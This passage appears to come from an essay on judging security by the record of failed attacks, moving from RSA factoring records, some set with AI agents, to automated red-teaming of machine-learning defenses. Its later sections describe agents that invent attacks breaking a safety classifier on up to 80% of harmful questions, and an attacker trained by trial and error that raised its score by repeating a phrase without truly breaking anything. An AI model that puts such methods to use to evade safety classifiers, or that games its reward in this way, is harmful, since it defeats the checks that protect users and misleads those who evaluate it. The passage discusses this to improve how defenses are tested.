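RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a much larger number. In 1991, the company RSA published a list of such large numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring some of them. Everyone knew what to attack, and anyone could check an answer by dividing. The company ended the contest in 2007, but people kept trying to factor the remaining numbers.

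Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that researchers factored RSA-250 in 2020 after several months of work on thousands of computers. That number has 829 bits (binary digits), and the record stood for more than six years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits according to *New RSA number factored*. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that AI agents helped.

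Sixteen days later, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). Ivezic reports that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

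The record stood for six years partly because few people were trying to break it. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computing, and called it "certainly feasible." In April 2020, a reader commenting on *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) took the slow progress as confirmation that factoring even a 1,024-bit number would cost many millions of dollars. The estimate may have been right, but slow progress was poor evidence for it.

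There is better evidence, because mathematicians can estimate how the cost grows. For the best published method on ordinary computers, the cost of factoring a number N is roughly proportional to

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

This makes RSA-260 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250, close to Thomé's figure. A 1,024-bit number would be about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years, about a month's work for 10,000 GPUs. A 2,048-bit number, a common size for keys today, would be about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896, so the September records leave keys of that size with a very large safety margin.

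A better method could still reduce that margin. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure. Developers of machine-learning defenses have no comparable formula for calculating how much harder a new classifier is to break than an old one, so they have to rely much more on the record of failed attacks.

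### Cheap automated attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because they must be tuned to each defense. The first results from AI agents seemed to support this claim. In March 2025, the best agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke only 21% of the research defenses.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invent attack algorithms without human help. An agent writes an algorithm, tests it with full access to the target's weights, and adds it to a pool of methods to build on. In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model for classifying harmful content. The agent's attacks succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous questions not used in the search, while none of the more than 30 existing methods exceeded 50%. The researchers want this kind of automated search to be the minimum test for any new defense.

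Progress like this makes past survival weaker evidence that a defense is robust. Suppose a 2024 contest would have found 80% of the breaks possible with the methods of the time, but only 30% of those possible today. With a starting share of 90%, the chance that the surviving defense is breakable rises from 64% to 86%, although nobody has changed the defense or attacked it again. The starting share should probably rise too, since better attackers make more defenses breakable.

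Automation also weakens some of Schneier's objections. At $125 an hour, 100 hours of an expert's time costs $12,500, more than a $10,000 prize. If a program can do similar work for $500, entering is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 5%. A program can log everything it tries and repeat the test on every new version of a defense and on dozens of planted flaws.

A search program's failures are still not independent, because every run may have the same blind spots. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks. Programs can also report false breaks. In one experiment, an attacker trained by trial and error learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defense's robustness. The team therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

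Organizers could use planted flaws to tell when an old result is out of date. They would keep secret any planted flaws that contestants missed, and test whether each new generation of automated attackers could find them. If a new attacker found most of those flaws, the real defense's earlier survival would be weak evidence of its security until the same attacker had tried to break it too.
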